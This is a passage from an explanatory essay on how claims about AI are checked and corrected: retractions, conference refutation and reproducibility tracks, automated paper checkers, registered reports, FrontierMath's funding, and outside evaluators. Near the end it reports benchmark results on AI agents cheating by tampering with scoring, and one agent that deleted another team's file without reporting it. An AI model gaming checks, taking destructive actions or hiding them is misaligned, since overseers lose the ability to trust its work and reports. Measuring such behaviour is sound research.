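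With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five problems in all, at a cost of over $220,000. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every subset has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The model disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^*n* as you like.

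So a reader with well-placed trust in late 2026 would believe that AI can solve important open problems in mathematics, expect it to fail at most of the hardest ones, and check what "resolved" means in each announcement. Saying that this reader trusts AI more, or trusts it less, would summarize that position poorly.

### What a source can do to regain trust

OpenAI presented the unit distance result very differently from the ten old solutions, publishing the proof with a companion paper in which outside mathematicians, including Bloom, confirmed and explained the argument. Tim Gowers of Cambridge and the Collège de France wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". Bloom asked whether people now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes".

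MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* connects this outside validation with the company's earlier missteps. The embarrassment may well have contributed, but a result this important would probably have attracted outside checking anyway. Readers who trusted the mathematicians who had read the proof could believe the new claim without forgiving OpenAI for October.

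A true claim can also damage trust in its source. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes announcement set off a debate about credit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize*, OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster posted about his and Alpöge's progress hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had written out its result in full for a proof checker, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes, so people could accept the mathematics and still object to the company's behaviour.

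### Failed replications and trust in psychology

Most experiments on trust in a whole field come from psychology, where many published findings have failed to replicate. In one large project, researchers repeated 100 published studies and judged only 39 percent of the replications successful. When later researchers added 207 other replications, the share rose to 64 percent, with effects 32 percent smaller than the originals, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

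That paper lists damage to public trust among the costs of the crisis, but whether lower trust is a cost depends on what people believed beforehand. People who assumed that nearly every published finding would replicate should trust psychology less after hearing these figures. Dismissing every finding is an overreaction, though, since more than half of those tested held up.

News of reforms doesn't reliably win trust back. In the experiments reviewed in *No harm in being self-corrective*, successful replications raised people's trust in science. But telling people that psychologists now share their data and register their plans in advance had no effect on trust in psychology, and neither did explaining why so many replications had failed. In one experiment, people trusted psychology less after reading about proposed reforms. The researchers suggested that readers may have been unpleasantly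 surprised that such precautions weren't already normal, or thought them too weak. The text about reforms also opened with failed replications, while the other texts opened with the history of psychology, so reading about the failures, rather than the reforms, may have lowered trust.

*No harm in being self-corrective* found that people rated individual researchers as more trustworthy and credible when the researchers criticised their own work and said they would adopt reforms. The finding is encouraging for a company that reports its own mistake, as Cursor did when it disclosed that it had trained Grok 4.5 on its own codebase. It is less relevant to OpenAI's apology over the Erdős problems, because people may be less impressed by an admission made after somebody else has exposed the error.

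### When readers see a retraction as censorship

People who already distrust an institution may treat its corrections as further proof against it. In *They Only Silence the Truth*, Abhari and Horvát (2025) analysed tweets about the two most widely shared retracted articles on COVID-19, posted before and after their retractions. One article used Surgisphere's data to link hydroxychloroquine to complications. The other, which the researchers call Rose21, circulated among opponents of vaccination as evidence that vaccines cause harm.

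Some people had seen the hydroxychloroquine paper as a political attack on Donald Trump, who had promoted the drug. They welcomed the retraction and shared it widely as proof that the journal had published the paper for political reasons. They were right that the paper was unreliable, but they took the retraction as evidence of corruption in science when it could equally have shown that science corrects itself.

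People who had shared Rose21 mostly ignored its retraction or described it as a conspiracy to hide the truth. According to PsyPost's *How social media twists retracted COVID-19 papers, fueling mistrust in science*, very few tweets had mentioned flaws in the paper before the retraction, whereas critics had pointed out problems with the hydroxychloroquine paper early on. Many readers may therefore have heard nothing beforehand to explain Rose21's retraction. On the journal's blog, Abhari and Horvát (2024) warn that vague or inconsistent retractions can make the regulation of science look like evidence that science is in decline.

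Censorship is usually not the reason a paper is retracted. In Quillette's *When Do Scholarly Retractions Become a Form of Censorship* (2025), a co-founder of Retraction Watch writes that only a handful of papers are retracted for political reasons and that about two-thirds of retractions result from misconduct. But readers who suspect a cover-up are unlikely to accept such figures from people who work in scientific publishing.

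The study covers two articles on one of the most politically divisive subjects of recent years, and its evidence is what people chose to tweet. It can't show that the retractions lowered anyone's trust, since the people who alleged a conspiracy probably distrusted the journals already. The clearest lesson for AI is that a correction should state the specific error in terms outsiders can check. Bloom did this in two sentences, explaining what "open" meant on his site and what GPT-5 had actually found, and it is hard to call that censorship. If a post simply disappears, people who missed the argument have to guess why.

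### What nobody has measured about AI

No published survey or experiment seems to measure how a correction changes trust in an AI company's later claims. The reactions to the Erdős posts come from journalists, rivals and professional AI commentators, so they don't show what ordinary readers concluded, or whether they still remembered the episode when OpenAI announced the unit distance result seven months later.

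Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing some people Weil's original post, others the post with Bloom's reply, and a third group neither. They could then ask everyone whether GPT-5 had solved the ten problems, whether they believed several other announcements by OpenAI and its competitors, and what they thought AI could do in mathematics. The announcements would have to include both sound and unsound ones. If people who saw the correction believed fewer unsound claims and just as many sound ones, their trust would be better placed. If they believed fewer of both, they might only have become more cynical.

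The researchers should also repeat the questions some months later, to find out whether people remember what Bloom corrected or only that somebody embarrassed OpenAI. Asking after a single day would be less useful, because people might still remember his reply perfectly well.

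## Can conferences and automated checkers correct published papers better?

A critic on social media can respond within hours, but nobody reviews the criticism first, and the flawed paper stays uncorrected. A conference could have specialists review a critique and then attach it to the paper. Automated checkers could scan far more papers than volunteers have time to read.

### The proposed refutations track

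Schaeffer and colleagues want large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably starting with a pilot. Researchers would submit critiques of earlier papers, including their own, and the conference would review and publish them like other research.

Schaeffer and colleagues object to social media partly because scientific disagreements there often turn into personal attacks, so onlookers can't tell an objection from a grudge. They also argue that comments on official review sites carry too little weight. In one case, Schaeffer posted a comment on a paper submitted to ICLR 2025, arguing that the paper deliberately suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews, rejected the paper, but the conference overruled that decision and gave it a Spotlight, a mark of distinction. This is one side's account,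 and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that such stories probably have another side.

Prize-winning papers have also drawn serious objections. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper claiming that condensing training data helps keep it private. Carlini and others replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. They also called the theory meaningless, because the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion.

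Reviewers on the new track would ask whether a critique is correct, supported by evidence they can check, and about something central to the paper. They would also expect a constructive tone and favour critiques that address influential papers and change what the field believes. That preference directs effort to the errors that mislead the most people, but it leaves little room for correcting one table in an obscure paper. It also gives critics little reason to report that a famous result holds up, since that changes few minds.

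Another rule would reject submissions that only dispute who deserves credit. One of the proposal's examples comes close to such a dispute. Francesco Orabona, a co-author of the proposal, objected that the core contribution of a 2023 prize-winning paper had appeared eight years earlier. Reviewers would have to decide whether his objection disputes only credit or also the paper's central claim of a new method.

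Reviewers might check that the criticised authors knew of the objections and had a proper chance to answer, and the authors could publish a response, as they can in many journals. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest inviting the criticised authors into the review in a "unique capacity", without settling whether they would get a vote. The criticised authors should probably be heard, because they know their experiments better than anyone, but not vote, because they have the most to lose.

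As a sample submission, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a critique of a paper that ICLR had chosen for a talk in 2025. They examined the paper's evidence, ran new experiments with its code, and concluded that the evidence did not support the paper's central claim. The sample illustrates the format, but it can't show whether reviewers would judge a bitterly disputed critique fairly.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss several objections to their plan. The main programme already accepts some important critiques, and a special track might attract nitpicking or coordinated campaigns against highly cited researchers. Refutations can also be wrong, as when the critics of one image-classifier defence found errors in their own experiments. As safeguards, Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict standards, author responses and perhaps several rounds of review.

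These safeguards need good reviewers, but Schaeffer and colleagues say elsewhere in the proposal that reviewers are unpaid, rushed and too few. They point out that a critic could spend much longer than a few weeks on a paper before submitting a critique. That should improve the critiques, but reviewers would still have only a few weeks to decide who is right.

### The reproducibility challenge

In 2026 NeurIPS adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which is narrower and older than the proposal. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR 2018 as a small experiment in which researchers picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Some university courses built their teaching around it. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the 2026 edition is the first to be an official track of a major machine learning conference.

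Reproducibility studies reach NeurIPS through a journal, Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which reviews papers all year. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that TMLR first accept a study, with minor revisions at most, and certify it as reproducibility work. Its authors or a TMLR area chair can then nominate it. The MLRC committee checks that it suits the track and chooses between a talk and a poster, but leaves the scientific review to TMLR. The authors then present the study at NeurIPS in Sydney, but it remains a TMLR paper and does not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

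A study may test only papers that a top machine learning conference or journal has published since 2025. This rules out most of the cases in Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal, including Doc2Vec from 2014 and the prize winner from 2022.

The track is open to confirmations as well as failures to reproduce, so a critic who finds that a result holds can still publish the study. It is less suited to correcting overclaims. The "model collapse" papers, for example, drew alarming conclusions from an unrealistic assumption, and simply rerunning their experiments would have confirmed the results. In a similar dispute today, a critic could test the claim under more realistic conditions, which the call allows as a study of generalisability. A critique of the reasoning alone would not fit, because reproducibility has to be the central focus. The call also includes no commitment to link a study to the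 paper it tests or to give that paper's authors a formal role.

MLRC (2026) announced 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present on 10 December. They are a small part of the conference, which has 88 papers in a separate track for journal papers (NeurIPS, 2026). It is too early to know whether any of the 16 will lead to an erratum or change what people cite.

### Speed, reach and coverage

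Suppose NeurIPS publishes a flawed paper in December 2025. A critic who spends the winter rerunning its experiments and submits to TMLR in the spring would present the result in December 2026, a year after the original. TMLR would publish the study some months earlier, but even that is far slower than the two days the MIT students took to publish their critique of the GPT-4 exam paper. A refutations track tied to the conference calendar would have similar delays. A year is too long to wait for a correction to a claim that people will discuss for a week, though it may be acceptable for a paper they will cite for a decade.

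Nobody has measured how many of a paper's readers hear about a reproducibility study. The MLRC authors will present only in Sydney, although NeurIPS is also meeting in Atlanta and Paris. Peer review doesn't guarantee an audience either, as the little-cited critique in Distill showed. Schaeffer and colleagues propose linking critiques to the original paper, which would probably reach more readers than a talk because people would come across the critique when they looked up the paper.

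Coverage is the weakest point. ICML alone accepted more than 2,200 papers in 2026, so even if each of the 16 MLRC studies had tested a different one, they would have covered less than 1 percent of them.

Neither scheme could have covered company posts such as Llama 4's leaderboard score or the GPT-4 system card, because no conference had published them. The GPT-4 exam paper and the materials-discovery paper were preprints, so the reproducibility track would have excluded them too. Both schemes also start after publication, whereas reviewers of registered reports assess the study plan before anyone knows the results.

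### Rerunning papers with agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, can reproduce papers on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face held a competition to test papers from ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and falsified or contested at least one in 23 percent. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12 percent.

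An automated judge graded the reports. Under Hugging Face's rules, fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim earned two points, and a small-scale test earned one. Confirming a claim therefore earned as much as refuting it, which almost never happens on social media. But the points also rewarded speed and volume, and leading contestants submitted hundreds of reports each.

The participants found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and some authors have begun corrections. The participants also made mistakes. One reproduction compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew its finding that a paper was wrong, according to Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*.

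Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. An unnamed user, replying to a post by the runner-up, ProCreations, explained how this can happen. One paper made a mathematical claim for values of a setting up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3, found that the claim failed, and got credit for falsifying it. Another participant tested lower values, dismissed a failure near 2/3 as slow convergence, and got credit for verifying the claim. The judge had graded each report on the evidence it contained. If this account is right, ProCreations had found a real counterexample, and a reader who saw only the other report would have missed it.

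A more intensive project produced even fewer full reproductions. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) describes how SAI, co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to check all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80 percent of the claims in only 8 of them. The other 97 papers were not necessarily wrong, since common obstacles included missing files, broken software and public models that were no longer online. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each.

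### What precision and recall measure

Having a language model read the paper without running anything is much cheaper. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR for less than 50 cents each. GPT-5 first listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables, then reviewed the list in a second pass to remove false alarms. It was instructed to ignore matters of judgement, such as novelty and the choice of experiments.

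The checker flagged 4.7 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in 99.2 percent of the papers. Most were minor. Depending on the venue, 24 to 36 percent of papers had at least one that might affect the results or how readers interpret them. The number of flags per paper has risen at all three venues:

| Venue | Earliest papers checked | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
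| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 |

How far to trust these figures depends on two measures:

precision = real mistakes flagged / all flags

recall = real mistakes flagged / all real mistakes

Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2 percent. About one flag in six was therefore a false alarm. Some false alarms came from errors in converting PDFs to text. In one paper, the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker flagged the formula without it.

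To measure the checker's recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60 percent of them on average. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, critical tweets had a recall of 8.3 percent for retractions, but retractions are much rarer than mistakes and often have other causes.

The two measures together give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes. If 83.2 percent of the 4.7 flags per paper are right, the checker caught about 3.9 real mistakes in the average paper. If those are 60 percent of the total, the average paper has about 6.5. This estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones and that precision is the same in all papers. However, Bianchi and colleagues measured precision only in papers with at least one potentially serious flag, and they judged the flags themselves.

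Longer papers could account for part of the upward trend, so Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper. The number of mistakes still rose. The trend could also reflect more false alarms in recent papers, for instance if their notation is harder to read. Sixty papers are too few to show whether precision changed from year to year.

### A theorem that was false

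Some of the mistakes are serious. One ICLR 2021 paper included a theorem that, under certain conditions, a type of neural network gives every graph (a set of points, some of them connected) a different representation. GPT-5 flagged a step in the proof, and a human reviewer then found a counterexample.

A counterexample with two graphs, each made of two unconnected points, disproves the theorem. The points have the values 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second. The network's single layer swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and the network represents each graph by pooling its values from before and after that layer. The layer turns the first graph's values into 1 and 3, and the second's into 0 and 2. Both pools therefore contain 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the network can't tell the graphs apart.

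A single mistake in an ICLR 2020 paper invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrase the faulty passages and identify the papers only by conference, year and topic. This spares the authors embarrassment, but someone who relies on one of these theorems won't learn from the study that it is false.

The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes. Reviewers judged 157 of the fixes correct, which is 75.8 percent of those proposed and 65 percent of all 240 mistakes.

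Checkers may be more precise when they also inspect a paper's code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a system that looked for mismatches between papers and their code. It reported 609 in 87 papers. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect, and 10 percent either incorrect or trivial. Each finding was quick to check because it pointed to specific places in the code and the paper.

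### A hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared how different systems did on them. He created some by altering statements and others by deleting something a careful reviewer would ask about, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Because the papers were all in psychology, his results may not carry over to AI research.

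The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. They would almost certainly have caught all 100 if their misses had been independent, so they tend to miss some of the same errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that some might have been left out.

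Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in other fields. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, they inserted errors into arXiv papers from eight subject areas. The best system caught 71.6 percent of them, and six models together caught 83.3 percent.

Litvak did not measure false positives, so his recall figures can't be judged properly. A system could catch every error by objecting to every sentence. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Its precision was about 14 percent if only the comments about planted errors were right, and 100 percent if all of them were. It was surely somewhere in between, because the papers had flaws before Litvak altered them.

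Pooling the systems makes this problem worse. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. An editor would have to sort through these to find the 22 errors that the best system missed but others caught.

### Who checks the flags?

For this reason, the main constraint on automated checking is human time. Running Bianchi and colleagues' checker on all 19,619 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 would cost less than $10,000. At about five flags per paper, it would produce roughly 98,000 flags, which would take more than 16,000 hours to check at ten minutes each. No conference has volunteers to spare for that, but authors could typically check the flags on their own paper in under an hour. Authors are therefore the obvious people to use such a checker, ideally before they submit.

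Dong and colleagues tried a version of this at STAI-X 2026, a small conference, after it had accepted 36 papers but before it published them. The papers' authors filled in a checklist for each experimental table and figure, explaining how to reproduce it and what might prevent that. An AI agent ran the code where it could and drafted requests for clarification or repair. Human reviewers decided which requests to send.

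The reviewers raised 20 issues about ten of the papers. The authors revised their code, supplied missing materials or explained what the code was supposed to do, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, although some results were never fully reproduced. The reviewers had leverage that critics on social media lack, because any paper with an open issue would have been left out of the proceedings.

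In the trial, 68 of the 85 failed reproduction checks gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. A check can fail because, for example, a result depends on private data or takes too long to compute. Counting every failed check as a faulty paper would therefore have greatly exaggerated the number of faulty papers. Of the 48 successful checks, 3 still revealed something that needed clarification or repair.

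Relying on the authors' explanations is risky because authors can excuse a weak result in advance. Dong and colleagues mention a test of another tool, which NeurIPS built to assess authors' checklists. The tool's assessments became more favourable when researchers rewrote the checklist explanations without changing the papers. Human reviewers can catch some of this if they read the paper as well as the agent's summary.

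A checker could read a company's announcement just as easily, and might detect that a chart contradicts the text or that a footnote undermines the headline. But it couldn't rerun a test if the company kept the model and prompts private.

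## Could claims be tested before they are announced?

Most checking of AI claims begins after researchers know their result and have a reason to defend it. Psychologists have tried moving some of the checking earlier, through registered reports. Before anyone collects the data, reviewers judge the study's question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish it.

### How a registered report works

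The authors first submit a plan that sets out their hypotheses, methods and analysis. Specialists review the plan and may ask for changes, such as a larger sample. If the editor thinks the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal accepts the study in principle. The authors collect their data only after that, then analyse them as planned and submit the full paper. The journal publishes the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors kept to the plan and discuss the findings properly.

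Researchers can make minor changes during the study if the editor agrees, and can add analyses they thought of later. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

Once a journal has accepted a study in principle, researchers gain little from trying different analyses until one gives an exciting result, and the journal can't reject the paper because the result is dull. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publicly post a time-stamped plan and follow it, is a weaker commitment because nobody has to review the plan or promise to publish the result.

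### The evidence from psychology

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

Some of this gap may come from which studies use the format. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* suggests that researchers may preregister when they expect a small effect, to make sure they can publish whatever the result. Registered reports also suit replications, and researchers tend to replicate studies they already doubt.

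These explanations can account for a low figure in registered reports, but not for one as high as 96 percent in ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies with 80 percent statistical power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect) would find support only about 80 percent of the time. To reach 96 percent without selection, psychologists would have to test only true hypotheses and run studies with 96 percent power. It is much more likely that many negative results went unpublished, or that authors kept analysing their data until they found a positive one.

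Parapsychology provides a useful check because most scientists think the effects it studies are zero. If they are right, about 5 percent of sound tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples of the format, compared 25 registered reports on psychic powers with 35 ordinary papers. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 tests were significant (8.4 percent), which is close enough to 5 percent to be chance. In the ordinary papers, 66 of 232 were significant (28.4 percent). Differences in topic did not seem to explain the gap.

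Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers judge the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. The reviewers rated each paper on 19 criteria, eight of them before learning the results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes the design. The reviewers rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and somewhat higher overall. They saw no clear difference in novelty or creativity, which counts against the worry that the format produces dull research.

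The study was not randomised, so more careful researchers may have chosen registered reports. The study team matched half of the pairs by author or journal to limit this problem. Reviewers may also have recognised the format and approved of it. The Center for Open Science, which announced the results in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), promotes the format and so is not a neutral party.

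The evidence that registered reports reduce selective reporting is fairly good, and the 96 percent figure is hard to explain away. But O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, wrote that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format works. A randomised trial would help a lot, and Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. Chambers and Tzavella (2021), who support the format, accept that it won't fix every cause of irreproducible research.

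### Trials in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried the format on a small scale. Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 reviewed and accepted papers before the authors ran their experiments. The organisers called this pre-registration, but *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) notes that most other fields would call it a registered report. Nobody seems to have compared the workshop papers with ordinary ones, as Scheel and colleagues did for registered reports in psychology, so it's unclear whether they contained fewer inflated results.

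In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer drafted questions that language technology researchers could answer in a preregistration plan, and argued for registered reports as a basis for "slow science". More recent proposals focus on AI systems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a 2025 protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers studies that use agents as subjects.

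Some researchers have started preregistering on their own. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), for example, reports a negative result on ways of shrinking language models. Its plans were plain text files added to a public repository before each pilot experiment. A small program was meant to enforce the procedure, but according to the paper, there is no evidence that it ever ran. The public timestamps still let outsiders check the order of events, which most machine learning papers don't make possible.

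However, preregistration timestamps are less convincing in AI than in psychology, because a machine learning researcher can run a public benchmark overnight, see the answer and register the "prediction" the next morning. A psychologist who needs 300 volunteers can't easily collect the data in secret before registering a plan. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) compares the field to epidemiology, where researchers mostly analyse data instead of running trials. A plan for data that already exist depends much more on the researchers' honesty.

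### What a benchmark study would fix in advance

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a company's new model is better than its old one at engineering exams. The group has 400 questions with solutions. A registered plan might contain these decisions:

| Item | What the group commits to |
|---|---|
| Model versions | The dated release of each model, with the same settings, tested in the same week |
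| Prompts | One prompt for both models, printed in full, without solved examples |
| Attempts | One answer per question, with a rerun only if the connection fails |
| Scoring | Two engineers mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | Other engineers remove unanswerable questions before either model sees them, and a refusal counts as wrong |
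| Main result | The difference in the share of correct answers, with a margin of error |

The line about exclusions matters because dropping questions after seeing the results can inflate a score, even when each deletion is reasonable. Suppose the new model gets 280 of the 400 questions right, or 70 percent. The researchers then go through its 120 wrong answers, find that 20 of those questions were badly worded, and drop them. The score rises to 280 out of 380, or 73.7 percent, but nobody has checked the wording of the questions that the model got right.

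Leaving the other choices open has a similar effect. With three possible prompts, two ways of scoring and two rules for exclusions, the group could run 12 versions of the comparison. If the models were equally good and each version had an independent 5 percent chance of showing a false lead for the new model, the chance of at least one false lead would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Versions of the same test overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. Testing many variants on a leaderboard and publishing the best creates the same problem.

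Reviewers could also ask whether 400 questions are enough. If *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the share on which exactly one of the two models is right, the margin of error on the lead is roughly

1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

With *d* at 20 percent and 400 questions, the margin is about 4.4 percentage points, so a three-point lead would prove little. Getting the margin down to three points would take about 850 questions. It is much better to learn this before paying engineers to mark 800 answers.

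Someone reviewing a plan for the GPT-4 exam paper would probably have asked why GPT-4 was grading its own answers and why it was given so many attempts. But the plan couldn't have ruled out every problem. If a developer has trained a model on the exam questions, the study will measure the wrong thing even if the researchers follow the plan exactly.

### When models change faster than review

The usual objection to having journals approve test plans in advance is that AI moves too fast. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026. If a journal took three months to approve a plan, many people would have stopped using the models by then.

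The plan doesn't have to name a model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers explore freely with today's models, then register a plan and confirm the result on the next model to be released. This is meant to reduce p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. A result that depends on a lucky prompt or setting often fails to appear in a different model.

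For this to work, the plan must fix the prompts, the sampling settings, and the rules for handling invalid answers and choosing the model. The proposal recommends naming eligible model families and setting limits on things like price and benchmark scores, so that an outsider could decide whether a new release qualifies. It also recommends deciding beforehand what to do if a new family appears or an old one is withdrawn.

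The method turns rapid change into an advantage and largely prevents peeking, since most researchers can't secretly experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. It suits claims about language models in general, but it can't test a company's claim that its latest model beats a competitor's, because the next model is a different product. When a test fails, it is also unclear whether the original result was a fluke or the new model behaves differently.

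*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), itself a preregistered study, reports that models hosted on shared servers gave unreliable measurements. Fixing a model's name and settings may therefore not make its answers repeatable, so researchers should state in their plan how many times they will repeat the whole test.

Researchers who can't wait for reviewers can preregister without them, as *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* recommends. They lose the reviewers' advice and the guarantee of publication, so negative results may still go unpublished. Reviewers could instead approve a benchmark and its scoring rules once, and testers could then apply them to each new model on the day it comes out. Professional outside testers already do much the same, but most of them have no independent reviewers.

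### Who owned FrontierMath?

Outside testers can report on a new model within days because they keep their tests ready. But good tests are expensive to build, and the companies that can best afford them also make the models.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but readers and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch got that permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, and then disclosed the funding in its paper.

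Epoch left out who owned the problems and who could see the answers. In January 2025 the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement, which a commenter called "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest". By 21 January Fortune had covered the dispute in *Manipulative and disgraceful* (Meyer, 2025), a headline quoting OpenAI's critics.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the solutions to all except a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had never prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was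 paying.

This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. A LessWrong commenter reasonably asked for the promise in writing. Even without training on the problems, a company that has the answers can use them to decide which version of a model to announce.

The 50 withheld solutions were a sensible but weak safeguard. A model that had seen the other 250 answers should do worse on the withheld set. But if a model can really solve 25 percent of the problems, its scores on the two sets could differ by about 13 percentage points in either direction by chance alone, even if the sets were equally hard. Epoch could have caught a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it would probably have missed one with a modest advantage.

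Public criticism worked quickly here because the missing facts were contract terms, which Epoch AI could publish. Epoch now has other large funding sources. Its page *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

Testers can avoid relying on developers for access by waiting until a model is on sale. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still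 using, and didn't report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The design implies at least 125 runs per model, so the difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be chance, but the difference between either one and Gemini 3.8 Flash could not.

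Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't leak into training data and contaminate the scores. As a result, outsiders can't read the instructions and argue about whether they were clear, as critics did with Palisade's shutdown test. The day after the launch, Gray Swan added a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark. Meta makes competing models, so readers need to know what it contributed.

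Low rates on one test don't show that a model rarely cheats. In July, the UK AI Security Institute had found cheating in all five of the leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). TechRadar nevertheless promoted its article on Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), with the line "The end of reward hacking?". The tracker gives readers a useful comparison that the developers did not produce, but it comes out after the launch posts.

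### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can test a model before its launch only if the developer gives them access. In the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors.

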